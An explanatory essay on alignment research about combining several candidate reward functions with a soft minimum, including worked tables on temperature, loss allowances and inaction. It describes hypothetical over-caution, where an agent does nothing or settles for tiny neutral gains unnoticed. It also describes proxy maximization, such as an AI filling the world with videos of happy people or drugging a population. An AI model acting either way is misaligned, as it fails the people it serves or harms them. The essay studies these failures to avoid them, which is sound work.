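# The soft minimum of candidate reward functions: inaction, over-caution and the choice of temperature

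## Several candidate reward functions and how to combine them

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, and an AI system that optimizes it looks for actions that lead to high numbers. The right function is hard to write down, so people who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend) often end up with several candidate reward functions that all fit what they know about the goal but give different values in new situations. The soft minimum is one way to choose actions without settling which candidate is right. It scores each action by combining its values under all the candidates, with extra emphasis on the low ones. A parameter called the temperature controls the emphasis. At a high temperature the score is close to the average of the values, and at a low temperature it is close to the lowest value.

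Both ends of that range cause problems. If the agent goes by the worst candidate, it may do nothing, because every action may look bad under at least one candidate. Going by the average may lead it to pursue a wrong candidate at the expense of the right one. The main questions about the method are whether some temperature avoids both problems and how to find it.

### Where the candidates come from

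Most everyday concepts are bundles of features that happen to go together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably came with it. Medicine has since separated those features, and a police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. *Concept Extrapolation* calls this separation model splintering, and calls it value splintering when a reward depends on the concept. A reward function that was clear in familiar cases then has several possible extensions, which agree about past cases and disagree about new ones.

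In CoinRun, a simple platform game used in machine learning, the coin sits at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the reward functions "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give identical rewards during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper and formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example with higher stakes in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He imagines an AI that learns its reward from videos of happy people. Two candidate reward functions, "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans", both fit every training example. But a sufficiently powerful AI could fill the universe with such videos, which would earn a very high reward under the second candidate and almost none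 under the first.

Armstrong also thinks the video reading fits the data better, because the data are videos. "Make humans happy" scores lower on probability or simplicity. He hopes the gap is small, since real happy people explain the footage far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He says he strongly believes this but has not proven it. If he is right, the true candidate will probably be on the list, but with less weight than a wrong one (a candidate's weight is its share of belief, and the weights sum to 1).

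The list of candidate reward functions can in principle be enormous. Armstrong describes a toy set of images in which a handwritten zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier can find hundreds, because almost any stroke of either digit is enough to tell the two classes apart. New, unlabelled images shorten the list. If some of them show a zero above a one, then "go by the top digit" and "go by the bottom digit" become the candidates worth separating, while strokes that always occur together can be treated as one feature. Nobody can write the final list at the start, because it depends on which features later stop occurring together, and a capable agent's own actions can cause that.

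### Goodhart's law and proxy maximization

An agent that picks one plausible candidate and optimizes it hard is subject to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Franklin and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that selecting for a proxy, a measurable or definable stand-in for the goal, also selects for any difference between the proxy and the goal.

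People use Goodhart's name for two claims, which Armstrong separates in *All I know is Goodhart*. The mild claim is only that the proxy and the goal differ. The serious claim is that maximizing the proxy makes the goal worse off. His example is a nail factory where the goal is true nails and the proxy is straight pieces of metal. As the agent gains control over the world's metal production, the number of straight pieces keeps rising while the number of true nails falls sharply. In what follows, "proxy maximization" always has the serious sense of pushing a proxy so far that the intended goal suffers.

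Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result can be terrible. Armstrong gives the example of a target defined by world GDP and human survival. It leaves out happiness, and pursuing the target more cleverly will not correct that omission.

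In the usual cases of Goodhart's law, success is hard to measure. A company owner who pays managers by the share price knows roughly what she wants, and so do they, but she has trouble measuring whether they achieve it. For an AI, the goal is hard to *define*, as Armstrong (2019) points out in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, and the proxy is the AI's actual motive instead of a check on some other motive. This difference helps because a designer can give an AI a best guess together with all the known uncertainty about that guess, whereas the owner can't trust her managers with a richer and vaguer goal. A list of candidate reward functions with weights is one way to write down the designer's uncertainty, but the designer must still decide what the agent should do with the list.

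### Averaging the candidates, or going by the worst

The textbook method is to choose the option with the highest weighted average value across the candidates. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) shows how odd this can look. In its example, a robot stands between two squares. One candidate gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right. With 50.1% of the weight on left and 49.9% on right, a robot that maximizes the average walks left and stays there forever.

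Armstrong defends the robot's policy by arguing that someone who knows "right" is the true reward, but doesn't know in advance which candidate will get the larger weight, would still prefer it to shuttling back and forth, because shuttling wastes turns on the middle square.

This defence, however, assumes that the true candidate is as likely as not to have the larger weight, and Armstrong himself expects otherwise in the video case. It also assumes that each further turn is worth as much as the last. Armstrong tries mildly diminishing returns, where the reward for another turn on a square is 1/(log n + 1) if the robot has already spent n turns there. The best policy then returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither weight is zero. The defence is weaker still when one candidate's gain is another's loss. With nearly equal weights, the averaging robot takes a square worth 1.5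 under one candidate and −0.1 under the other.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that averaging addresses the problem at all. A weighted sum of slightly wrong reward functions is itself slightly wrong, so if such functions are dangerous under heavy optimization, there is little reason to expect the sum to be safe. Averaging gives the agent only a weak reason to hedge by choosing options that have some value under every candidate. The agent will still accept an outcome that is terrible under one candidate for moderate gains under many others. Demski estimates that, in the worst case, the true candidate needs more than half the total weight to be sure of having any influence on the agent's choice.

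Armstrong replied in the comments that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward falls steeply when some key ingredient is lost, the average will fall steeply too, and the damage will probably be limited. That seems right, but it means that the safety of averaging depends on the shape of the true reward function, and designers who knew that shape would have much less need for a list of candidates.

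One of Armstrong's own results supports Demski here. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the true goal equals the proxy plus an unknown error, and any error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel in the average, so the agent maximizes the proxy as if it had no uncertainty. If the agent also knows that maximizing the proxy does worse than some default policy, the symmetry breaks and its behavior changes. A commenter objected that the agent might find a different extreme policy that this knowledge doesn't rule out.

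The alternative, the hard minimum, is to score each option by its value under whichever candidate rates it worst, then choose the option with the best score. It uses no weights. Its attraction is that a gain under one candidate can never make up for a disaster under another. Worst-case planning is sometimes plainly correct. A reader of Armstrong's 2021 essay gave the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. The opponent places the mines to hit the vehicle, so the driver should plan for the worst layout.

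Armstrong argues in that essay mostly against the minimum. In his example, one of a trillion trillion variables must not go negative, and nobody knows which. An agent using the minimum rule has to treat them all as critical. If one is already negative, the agent will give up unlimited amounts of nearly everything else of value for an infinitesimal chance of bringing that variable back above zero.

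Armstrong adds a more general argument. Anyone who proposes a minimum, or a smoothed version of one, should have some reason to think it will work. That reason is information about how bad certain outcomes are, so a designer can build it into the candidates and then average them instead. Armstrong describes the argument as not fully proven, and he concedes that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case a cruder rule could be safer in practice. This concession matters because a designer who suspects that the weights are off, but doesn't know in which direction, has nothing specific to build in.

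### Armstrong's conservative mix

Armstrong has also proposed rules that give extra weight to low scores without depending only on the lowest. For the video case he suggests maximizing log R1 + log R2, where R1 is the reward for happy humans and R2 the reward for videos of them. *The Geometric Expectation* explains that this is the same as maximizing the product R1 × R2, which is what parties maximize in Nash bargaining, a standard model of how to divide gains. If either reward is near zero, so is the product, unless the other reward is very large.

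Suppose the agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of R1 or one of R2. If it maximizes an average with slightly unequal weights, it puts all 100 into the reward with the larger weight. An agent that maximizes the log mix splits them evenly, because the log mix is highest when the product of R1 and R2 is highest, and 50 × 50 is 2,500 while 90 × 10 is 900. Armstrong expects the log-mix agent to make many videos of happy humans and also many happy humans.

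In 2022 he told AXRP, "Conservative combination is more a placeholder than a full method," and offered it as an example to build on. It works well when the candidates merely differ, since an agent unsure whether to value paperclips or human flourishing can produce plenty of both. It works badly when they are strictly opposed, as when one rewards human happiness and another puts a positive value on extreme suffering.

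Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a tamer case with Armstrong. One candidate always favours a high bank balance. Another favours a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one from then on. Past that length the two are opposed, and combining them gives no useful guidance. Armstrong's answer was to ignore candidates that flip for no reason visible in the person's preferences or behaviour. This is sensible, but it relies on choosing the list well rather than on the combining rule, and a single strange candidate can make a cautious rule unreasonable. Caution can be wasteful even with a good list. Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2019 essay, objected that an agent hedging forever could spend astronomical resources on values people don't hold.

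### Three candidates and three options

All these rules assume that the candidates use comparable scales. Otherwise, a candidate with 1% of the weight and rewards a hundred times too large would count as much as a correctly scaled candidate with all the weight. Even when the scales are comparable, the rules can disagree, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are three candidate reward functions, each with a weight of one third. A rewards happy people, B rewards videos of happy people, and C rewards people running their own lives, which everyone in the training videos happened to be doing. The agent has three options. It can do nothing, which scores 0 under every candidate. It can do something modest, such as throwing parties, filming them, and pestering people a little to attend. Or it can do something extreme, putting the whole population on mood drugs in front of permanent cameras.

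| Option | A | B | C | Average | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Extreme | 30 | 20 | −10 | 13.3 | −10 |

The extreme option wins under the average by a wide margin. If A and B keep equal weights, the modest option overtakes the extreme one only when C has more than about 70% of the total weight.

The hard minimum selects inaction. The modest option gains 3 under A and 2 under B, but it loses half a point under C, and that loss alone would rule it out even if C had a weight of one in a million.

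The log mix can't score this table as it stands, because logarithms need positive numbers. Adding a large enough constant to every entry fixes that, but the choice of constant can change which option wins. With 11 added, the modest option wins with a product of 1,911, against 1,331 for doing nothing and 1,271 for the extreme option. With 12 added, the extreme option wins with 2,688, against 2,415 for the modest option.

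The soft minimum, −(1/β) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−βxᵢ), handles negative numbers without any such repair. Here pᵢ is the weight of candidate i, xᵢ is the option's value under that candidate, and β (the sharpness) is 1 divided by the temperature. The soft minimum agrees with the average when β is near 0, so it picks the extreme option, and with the hard minimum when β is very large, so it picks inaction. Is there a range of β in between where it picks the modest option, and how wide is that range?

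## The soft minimum and its temperature

With equal weights, the soft minimum in the example picks the extreme option when β is below about 0.088, the modest option when β is between about 0.088 and 2.19, and inaction when β is higher. The useful middle range is fairly wide, since its upper end is about 25 times its lower end. It corresponds to temperatures T between about 0.46 and 11.4.

### How the score changes with β

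For example, the modest option has values of 3 under A, 2 under B and −0.5 under C. With β = 1, the formula converts each value x to exp(−x), giving 0.050, 0.135 and 1.649. The average of these is 0.611, its natural logarithm is −0.49, and reversing the sign gives a score of 0.49. This is between the worst value of −0.5 and the plain average of 1.5. The score leans towards the worst value because exp(−x) grows quickly as x falls, so C supplies 90% of the sum.

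| β | Temperature | Nothing | Modest | Extreme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very high | 0 | 1.50 | 13.33 | Extreme |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 1.45 | 5.85 | Extreme |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.33 | Modest |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 | −7.80 | Modest |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | −8.90 | Modest |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.13 | −9.63 | Nothing |
| Very large | Near 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −10 | Nothing |

The top and bottom rows are the two limits. When β is near 0, exp(−βx) is close to 1 − βx, so the weighted sum is about 1 − βm, where m is the weighted average. Its logarithm is about −βm, and multiplying by −1/β gives m. When β is very large, the worst candidate's term dominates the sum. If that candidate has value x and weight p, the score is about x + (1/β) ln(1/p), which approaches x as β grows.

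Short of the limit, C's weight still matters. If C had a weight of one in a million and A and B shared the rest equally, the useful range of β would run from about 1.12 to 27.6. The ratio between the ends of the range would be nearly the same as under equal weights, but β = 1, which works well under equal weights, would now select the extreme option.

The formula is much older than its use on candidate reward functions. For a gambler with exponential utility, a standard model of constant caution, it gives the guaranteed payoff she would accept in place of the gamble. Economists call this the certainty equivalent. Its negative is the entropic risk measure, as *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) points out, though some writers use that name for the certainty equivalent itself. In those uses, the xᵢ are payoffs in different outcomes and the pᵢ are the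 outcomes' probabilities. Applying the formula to candidate reward functions treats the question of which one is right like a gamble.

### Effective weights

The formula also determines how much each candidate influences the choice. If an option's value under candidate i rises slightly, the score rises by wᵢ times as much, where

wᵢ = pᵢ exp(−βxᵢ) / Σ pⱼ exp(−βxⱼ).

This is the derivative of the soft minimum with respect to xᵢ. The wᵢ sum to 1, so they act as a second set of weights: the pᵢ shifted towards the candidates that give the option low rewards. For the modest option at β = 1, these effective weights are about 3% for A, 7% for B and 90% for C. They also differ between options at the same β, so no fixed change to the original weights could reproduce them. At β = 0.05, for example, C has an effective weight of 37% for the modest option and 74% for the extreme one.

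Every effective weight is positive, so improving an option under any candidate raises its score. Improving it under the candidate that gives it the lowest reward usually raises the score most, which gives the agent a reason to hedge.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a study from Apple, used an equal-weight soft minimum to train language models on up to 17 reward signals at once, out of concern that an average can let a good score for correctness hide a failure on safety or formatting. In one test, the researchers added random errors to the labels behind one weak signal and measured its share of the effective weight. At the highest error rate, the corrupted signal received about 1.2 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 2.1 times under the hard minimum. Neither rule can detect that a signal is unreliable, but the soft minimum gives it less weight. The corruption made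 no detectable difference to the models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, so the result shows where the training pressure goes but gives little evidence about how much harm it does.

For small β there is a simpler approximation. Write each value as xᵢ = m + dᵢ, where m is again the weighted average and dᵢ is candidate i's departure from it. Then exp(−βm) factors out, and the score is

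m − (1/β) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−βdᵢ).

When every βdᵢ is small, exp(−βdᵢ) is about 1 − βdᵢ + β²dᵢ²/2. The departures average to zero, so the sum is about 1 + β²V/2, where V is the variance of the option's value across candidates. The logarithm of this is about β²V/2, which leaves

score ≈ m − (β/2)V.

At high temperatures, the agent approximately takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The modest option has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.2, while the extreme option has an average of 13.3 and a variance of 289. Under this approximation, the modest option overtakes the extreme one at β = 0.083, close to the exact value of 0.088.

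Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) found the same trade-off in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*. They simulated an investor who splits money among 30 assets, where assets with higher expected returns also have more variable returns. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 made the investor's returns steadier but lower on average.

The approximation fails at larger β because its penalty can grow without limit. At β = 2 it scores the modest option at −0.67, which is lower than the option's value under any candidate. The exact score is 0.05.

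### An opponent who reweights the candidates

There is another way to arrive at the same score. Suppose an opponent can replace the weights pᵢ with any other weights qᵢ, and wants the option to look as bad as possible. The opponent must pay for the change, and the price depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This measures how far the new weights depart from the old ones. It is zero when they are equal, and large when q puts a lot of weight on something to which p gives little. If the opponent pays T for each unit of divergence, the option's value after the opponent's best move is exactly the soft minimum:

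soft minimum = min over q of [ Σ qᵢxᵢ + T · KL(q‖p) ].

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives a short proof. For any q, the expression in brackets exceeds the soft minimum by T · KL(q‖w), where w is the set of effective weights. This excess is never negative and is zero only when q = w, so the effective weights are the opponent's best move. For the modest option at β = 1, reweighting lowers the average from 1.5 to −0.22. Adding the opponent's penalty of 0.71 to this new average gives the score of 0.49.

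At a high temperature, the penalty for moving the weights is large, so the opponent moves them little and the agent faces something near the plain average. At a low temperature, the penalty is small, and the opponent can put nearly all the weight on the worst candidate. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe the intermediate cases as facing an adversary of limited rationality. The hard minimum is then the case where the adversary is perfectly rational.

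Economists call this rule multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 to describe someone who has one model of the economy and fears it is wrong. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes a close relative, in which the opponent has a fixed limit on divergence and faces no penalty within it. The temperature then becomes the Lagrange multiplier on that limit, which is roughly how much the opponent would gain, per unit, from a slightly higher limit. A designer who finds it hard to choose a penalty per unit of divergence may find it easier to say how far off the weights could be.

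Hashidate also distinguishes two kinds of doubt that are easy to confuse. In his example, an investor has two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on how the remaining probability splits between a boom and a crash. She may fear that whichever forecast she uses is wrong, or that she has put the wrong weights on the two. Each fear can have its own temperature, and Hashidate proves that they combine into a single soft minimum, applied to the average forecast, only when the two temperatures are equal.

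A soft minimum across candidate reward functions penalizes only uncertainty about the weights. If each xᵢ is an option's expected value under candidate i, a gamble with the same expected value under every candidate carries no penalty, however widely its outcomes vary. An agent that should also be careful about ordinary risk needs another way to account for it.

### The temperature as a loss allowance

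The soft minimum limits how badly the chosen option can do under any one candidate. All the terms in the sum are positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

Σ pⱼ exp(−βxⱼ) ≥ pᵢ exp(−βxᵢ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −1/β, which reverses the inequality, gives

xᵢ ≥ soft minimum − ln(1/pᵢ)/β.

Suppose the agent chooses an option that scores at least as well as inaction. Inaction scores 0, so the option's soft minimum is at least 0, which implies that xᵢ is at least −T ln(1/pᵢ). The option's loss under candidate i is therefore at most T ln(1/pᵢ), however high its reward under the other candidates. This limit is proportional to the temperature.

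In the example, each candidate has a weight of one third and ln 3 is about 1.1, so the allowance is about 1.1 times the temperature, or 2.2 at T = 2. The modest option lowers the reward under C by half a point, which is within the allowance. The extreme option lowers it by 10 points, which is far outside the allowance, and raising that option's value under A from 30 to 30 trillion wouldn't change that.

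The allowance also explains most of the useful range. The extreme option's loss of 10 fits within the allowance only if T is at least 9.1, or β at most 0.110. The modest option's loss of 0.5 fits up to β = 2.20. These limits are close to the exact values of β at which the two options fall below inaction, 0.104 and 2.19. The agent switches from the extreme option to the modest one slightly earlier, at β = 0.088, because the extreme option must beat the modest option's score as well as zero. The limits are this close to the exact values because A and B gain so much from both options. If their gains were small, they would offset less of C's loss, and the agent would reject each option at a lower β.

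A candidate with less weight gets less protection, but the protection weakens slowly as the weight falls. The allowance, or the loss the agent may impose on a candidate, is 0.7T for a candidate with half the weight, 4.6T for one with 1%, and 13.8T for one with a millionth. This helps with Armstrong's worry that the true candidate may be on the list with less weight than a wrong one. If a designer gives the true candidate a tenth of the weight it deserves, its allowance rises by only 2.3T. A candidate missing from the list gets no protection.

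The same reasoning covers mixtures of candidates. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses a more general version, in which the average under any new weights q is at least the soft minimum minus T · KL(q‖p). Putting all the weight on candidate i makes the divergence ln(1/pᵢ), which gives the bound above. The paper considers uncertainty about physics but not about goals, and uses the inequality to limit the probability of a bad result when an agent's environment differs from the one it trained in. In one experiment, agents learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then had to balance poles of lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent did much worse when the length changed, and training with an exponential criterion made the agent more robust.

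The guarantee only compares the option with inaction, so it depends on every candidate scoring inaction at 0. It also measures each loss in the candidate's own units.

### Units

The temperature has the same units as the rewards, so its value means nothing until those units are fixed. If every value in the table is multiplied by a constant c, then

−(1/β) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−βcxᵢ) = c × [ −(1/(cβ)) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−cβxᵢ) ].

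The right-hand side is c times the soft minimum of the original values with sharpness cβ. Multiplying by a positive c doesn't change which option is best, so rescaling all the rewards by c has the same effect on the choice as replacing β with cβ. If the values in the example were ten times as large, the useful range of β would run from 0.0088 to 0.22. The agent would then do nothing at β = 1, where it previously chose the modest option.

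*Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that save against uncertain income, with a caution parameter that works like β. With logarithmic utility and a yearly discount factor of 0.96, a parameter value of 1 is extremely cautious, although it looks moderate, because it corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 26.

Changing β can't correct for candidates that use different scales. Montero and colleagues avoid this problem by standardizing each reward signal before combining the signals. They have the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then subtract the group's average from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. This makes signals of very different sizes comparable, but it also moves the zero to the average answer in the group, so the loss guarantee no longer refers to inaction.

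Adding the same constant to every entry in the table raises every score by that constant and leaves the ranking unchanged, unlike in the log mix. But adding k to one candidate's values for every option is equivalent to multiplying its weight by exp(−βk) and then renormalizing the weights. At β = 1, adding one point to all of C's values cuts its weight, relative to the others, to 37% of what it was. So where each candidate's zero is set affects the choice, even though it doesn't change how that candidate ranks the options.

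### The other formula called a soft minimum

Other authors use the name for a different formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a "Soft MaxMin" objective as

Σ xᵢ exp(−αxᵢ) / Σ exp(−αxᵢ).

This is the average of the values under the effective weights, with equal pᵢ and α in place of β. It has the same two limits, the plain average when α is small and the worst value when α is large. It is the average after the opponent's reweighting, without the penalty added back, so at the same setting it is never higher than the logarithmic form. For the modest option at α = 1 it gives −0.22, and the agent prefers inaction. The useful range of α in the example is about 0.040 to 0.77, so a β tuned for one formula will usually be wrong for the other.

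*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) compares the versions of the two formulas that approximate a maximum and finds that the weighted average approaches the maximum faster. It also shows that the logarithmic form can match any value of the weighted average with some choice of β. That β depends on the numbers being combined, however, so a single β will not in general rank several options as the weighted average does.

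The larger difference is that raising an already high value can lower the weighted average. If M is the current average under the effective weights, its derivative with respect to xᵢ is

wᵢ(1 − α(xᵢ − M)),

which is negative whenever xᵢ is more than 1/α above M. Take the modest option at α = 1 and suppose the parties make people happier, so that A's value rises from 3 to 4. The score falls from −0.22 to −0.27. The improvement reduces A's effective weight, more of the weight goes to C, and C's value is the negative one. If the parties become duller and A's value drops from 3 to 1, the score rises to −0.09. An agent following this rule would have a reason to make people less happy even though no candidate wants that. The logarithmic form moves the right way, rising from 0.49 to 0.51 with the better parties and falling to 0.33 with the duller ones.

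The approximation m − (β/2)V has the same fault when a value is more than 1/β above the average, because an unusually good value raises the variance just as an unusually bad one does. It is a safe guide to the soft minimum at high temperatures, but an agent that maximized it directly could lose value.

Skalse and Abate offer their formula as one way to smooth the minimum, and their main result applies to both versions. They prove that a single ordinary reward function, which assigns a number to each step, can reproduce a ranking based on several reward functions only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of them. A soft minimum isn't such a sum, so the designer can't combine the candidates into one reward function and train the agent in the usual way. Intuitively, when one action earns reward under one candidate and another action earns it under a second, the better choice may depend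 on how much reward has accumulated under each so far. Skalse and Abate suggest instead adjusting the agent's policy in whatever direction raises the combined score. This requires a smooth formula, so either soft minimum can be used but the hard minimum can't.

The weighted average has also caused trouble in training. Asadi and Littman, in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), studied the corresponding soft maximum in programs that estimate the value of actions by repeatedly updating their estimates. In one of their examples, the updates had two fixed points, where updating leaves the estimates unchanged. Some updates moved the estimates away from both, and progress between the two was extremely slow. They recommended the logarithmic form instead.

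## Why the hard minimum can prefer doing nothing

As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft minimum approaches the hard minimum, and the agent in the example does nothing. Inaction has a value of 0 under every candidate, so its hard minimum is 0. Another option beats inaction only if its value is above 0 under every candidate.

### The veto

A negative score from any one candidate is therefore enough to rank an option below doing nothing, regardless of the size of the loss or the candidate's weight. For example, doing nothing ranks above an option worth a million under A and B but −0.001 under C.

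Adding a candidate to the list can shrink the set of options that beat inaction but can't enlarge it. Suppose each option has a 90% chance of beating inaction under each candidate, and these chances are independent. With ten candidates, about 35% of the options beat inaction under all of them. With fifty, about 0.5% do. Real candidates overlap a lot because they all fit the same data, so the set would shrink more slowly. Still, a designer who fears that the list omits the true reward function has a reason to lengthen it, and a longer list may leave the agent with fewer options that beat inaction.

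Adding a candidate can change the minimum only if it rates some option lower than all the existing candidates do. A copy of an existing candidate therefore has no effect, though it would usually give that candidate extra weight in an average. A compromise between existing candidates has no effect either. For example, the midpoint of A's and C's values can never be lower than both.

The veto also makes the rule attractive, since it protects people from the mood drugs and the cameras if C is the true reward function. And the agent may lose little by doing nothing if it can stop and ask someone what to do. But the veto applies to asking too, so the agent can't ask if even one candidate gives a tiny penalty for interrupting people.

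### Hedging between options

So far the agent has had to pick a single option. It could instead toss a weighted coin, or use one option for part of the population and another for the rest. Assume that a half-and-half mixture is worth the average of the two options' values under each candidate, and that the agent works out these averages before it takes the minimum. (The order matters, and an agent that took the minimum first would often choose differently.)

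A fourth option for the agent is to set up local councils where people make their own decisions, and to film the meetings. The meetings are tedious, which makes people slightly less happy. The footage is passable, and people run much more of their own lives.

| Option | A | B | C | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Extreme | 30 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
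| Councils | −1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Half modest, half councils | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |

The modest option loses to inaction because of its score under C, and the councils lose to it because of their score under A. Half of each is a gain under all three candidates, because the parties make up for the tedious meetings and the councils for the pestering. The best mixture is about 59% modest and 41% councils, which scores 1.35 under both A and C and a little more under B.

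However, the agent can get a higher minimum if it also uses the extreme option. A mixture of one-ninth extreme and eight-ninths councils gives 2.44 under A, 3.11 under B and 2.44 under C, which is the highest minimum of any mixture. If the mixture is a lottery, the agent takes a one-in-nine chance of drugging the entire population. Under C, that chance lowers the expected reward by 1.11, but the councils add 3.56, so C's veto no longer applies. If the agent divides the population instead, it drugs a ninth of the people. The calculation then assumes that this is exactly a ninth as bad as drugging everyone, which few people would accept. Hedging ends the inaction here, but it can also allow the option that the veto was meant to block.

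### The exact condition for inaction

Without the councils, no mixture helps, because both of the other options lose under C. In general, when mixtures are allowed, inaction is a best choice under the hard minimum if and only if some weights qᵢ on the candidates make it a best choice on average, meaning that no option has a positive average value under those weights.

For one half of the proof, suppose such weights exist. The weighted average value of any mixture is then an average of numbers that are 0 or less, so it is also 0 or less. The lowest of several numbers can't be higher than their weighted average, so the mixture's hard minimum is at most 0, which inaction already achieves.

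The other half uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine that the agent picks a mixture, an opponent picks the weights q, and the agent receives the mixture's average value under those weights. If the opponent moves second, the best reply is to put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest value, so the agent receives the hard minimum. With finitely many options and candidates, the theorem says that the order of moves doesn't matter:

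max over mixtures of [ min over q of Σ qᵢxᵢ ] = min over q of [ max over mixtures of Σ qᵢxᵢ ],

where xᵢ is now the mixture's value under candidate i. The left side is the best hard minimum that the agent can reach. If inaction is a best choice, the left side is 0, and so is the right side. The opponent therefore has some weights under which even the agent's best reply averages no more than 0, and these are the weights in the condition.

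In the original example, the condition is satisfied by putting all the weight on C, or by giving C at least 83% and splitting the rest equally between A and B. Once the councils are available, no weights satisfy it. The modest option averages 0 or less only if C has at least six times A's weight, and the councils do only if A has at least four times C's weight. Both can be true only if A and C have no weight, which leaves all the weight on B, and both options are gains under B.

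The condition means that an agent that does nothing under the hard minimum behaves like an ordinary averaging agent with pessimistic weights. Whether the inaction is reasonable depends on whether anyone would accept those weights. A designer who gives C a one in three chance might be persuaded that 83% is a sensible precaution. A designer who gives it a one in a million chance would not, yet the agent does nothing in both cases. The hard minimum lets the opponent move the weights that far without the penalty that the soft minimum imposes.

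Inaction can also win when no single candidate scores every option below doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 under both of two candidates, and two options are worth (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Each option is a gain under one candidate but averages −0.5 across the two. Every mixture of the options has the same average, so its minimum is below 0. A mixture can beat inaction when the gains are large enough to outweigh the losses. If the options are worth (2, −1) and (−1, 2), an equal mixture gives 0.5 under both candidates.

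Mixing interventions stops working when some candidate rates every intervention as a loss. Suppose a fourth candidate rewards people being left alone by AI systems, and both the parties and the councils score −1 under it. Every mixture of them then scores −1 too. This candidate is plausible because the people in the training videos were, as far as anyone knows, living without an AI that organized their lives. A reward for "happy people whom no AI disturbs" would therefore fit the videos as well as a reward for "happy people" does.

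### Outcomes near neutral

Even when some option passes every veto, the hard minimum ranks options only by their lowest value. Suppose the agent can put up one cheerful poster, which is worth 0.01 under every candidate. The poster beats an option worth 1,000 under A and B and −0.01 under C. It would still win if that option were worth 0.005 under C, which would make it a gain under all three. Mixing doesn't help if the poster is the agent's best option under C, because including anything else lowers the value under C.

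The agent therefore looks for outcomes that score close to neutral under every candidate, with the lowest score slightly above 0. A capable agent will usually find some, since small, inoffensive changes are easy to make. It will then choose tiny benefits over large ones, and the designer may not notice, because the agent is doing something and nobody is complaining.

The problem can be worse if the neutral point (the outcome that a candidate scores as 0) is not the present state of affairs. Suppose A adds up happiness and subtracts unhappiness, B counts videos, and C counts decisions that people make for themselves minus decisions that others make for them. An empty town then scores 0 under all three. If the modest option still has a value of −0.5 under C, the hard minimum ranks the empty town above it. What should count as neutral is a separate question, but the hard minimum is unusually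 sensitive to the answer because what it accepts or rejects depends on where 0 is.

### Candidates that are near opposites

Daniel Filan's objection about the bank balance is stronger under the hard minimum. Once the Bitcoin blockchain is long enough for his two candidates to differ, any option worth x under one is worth −x under the other. With half the weight on each and none on any other candidate, every option averages 0. By the condition above, inaction is then a best choice, whatever other candidates are on the list. Any option that affects the balance is worse than inaction, because its value is negative under one of the two. An option that doesn't affect the balance can at best tie with inaction, even if it is an enormous gain under all the other candidates.

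When two candidates are nearly but not exactly opposed, some actions can still beat doing nothing. Write one candidate's value for an option as s + u and the other's as s − u, where s is the part they share and u is the part they dispute. Both values are positive only when s is larger than the size of u. If both candidates also reward the account holder's health, a treatment with s = 2 that raises the balance by 1 scores 3 and 1, so it beats doing nothing. If the same treatment raises the balance by 3, it scores 5 and −1, so it loses to doing nothing. The agent could avoid this loss by combining half of that treatment with half of another that also has s = 2 but lowers the balance by 3, which would score 2 under both candidates.

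Whether two candidates are opposed can depend on the options available. Armstrong's paperclip-maker and his advocate of human flourishing are compatible because each can have plenty. That is true when the paperclips are made from metal nobody is using, but making them from the metal in a bridge takes away something people need.

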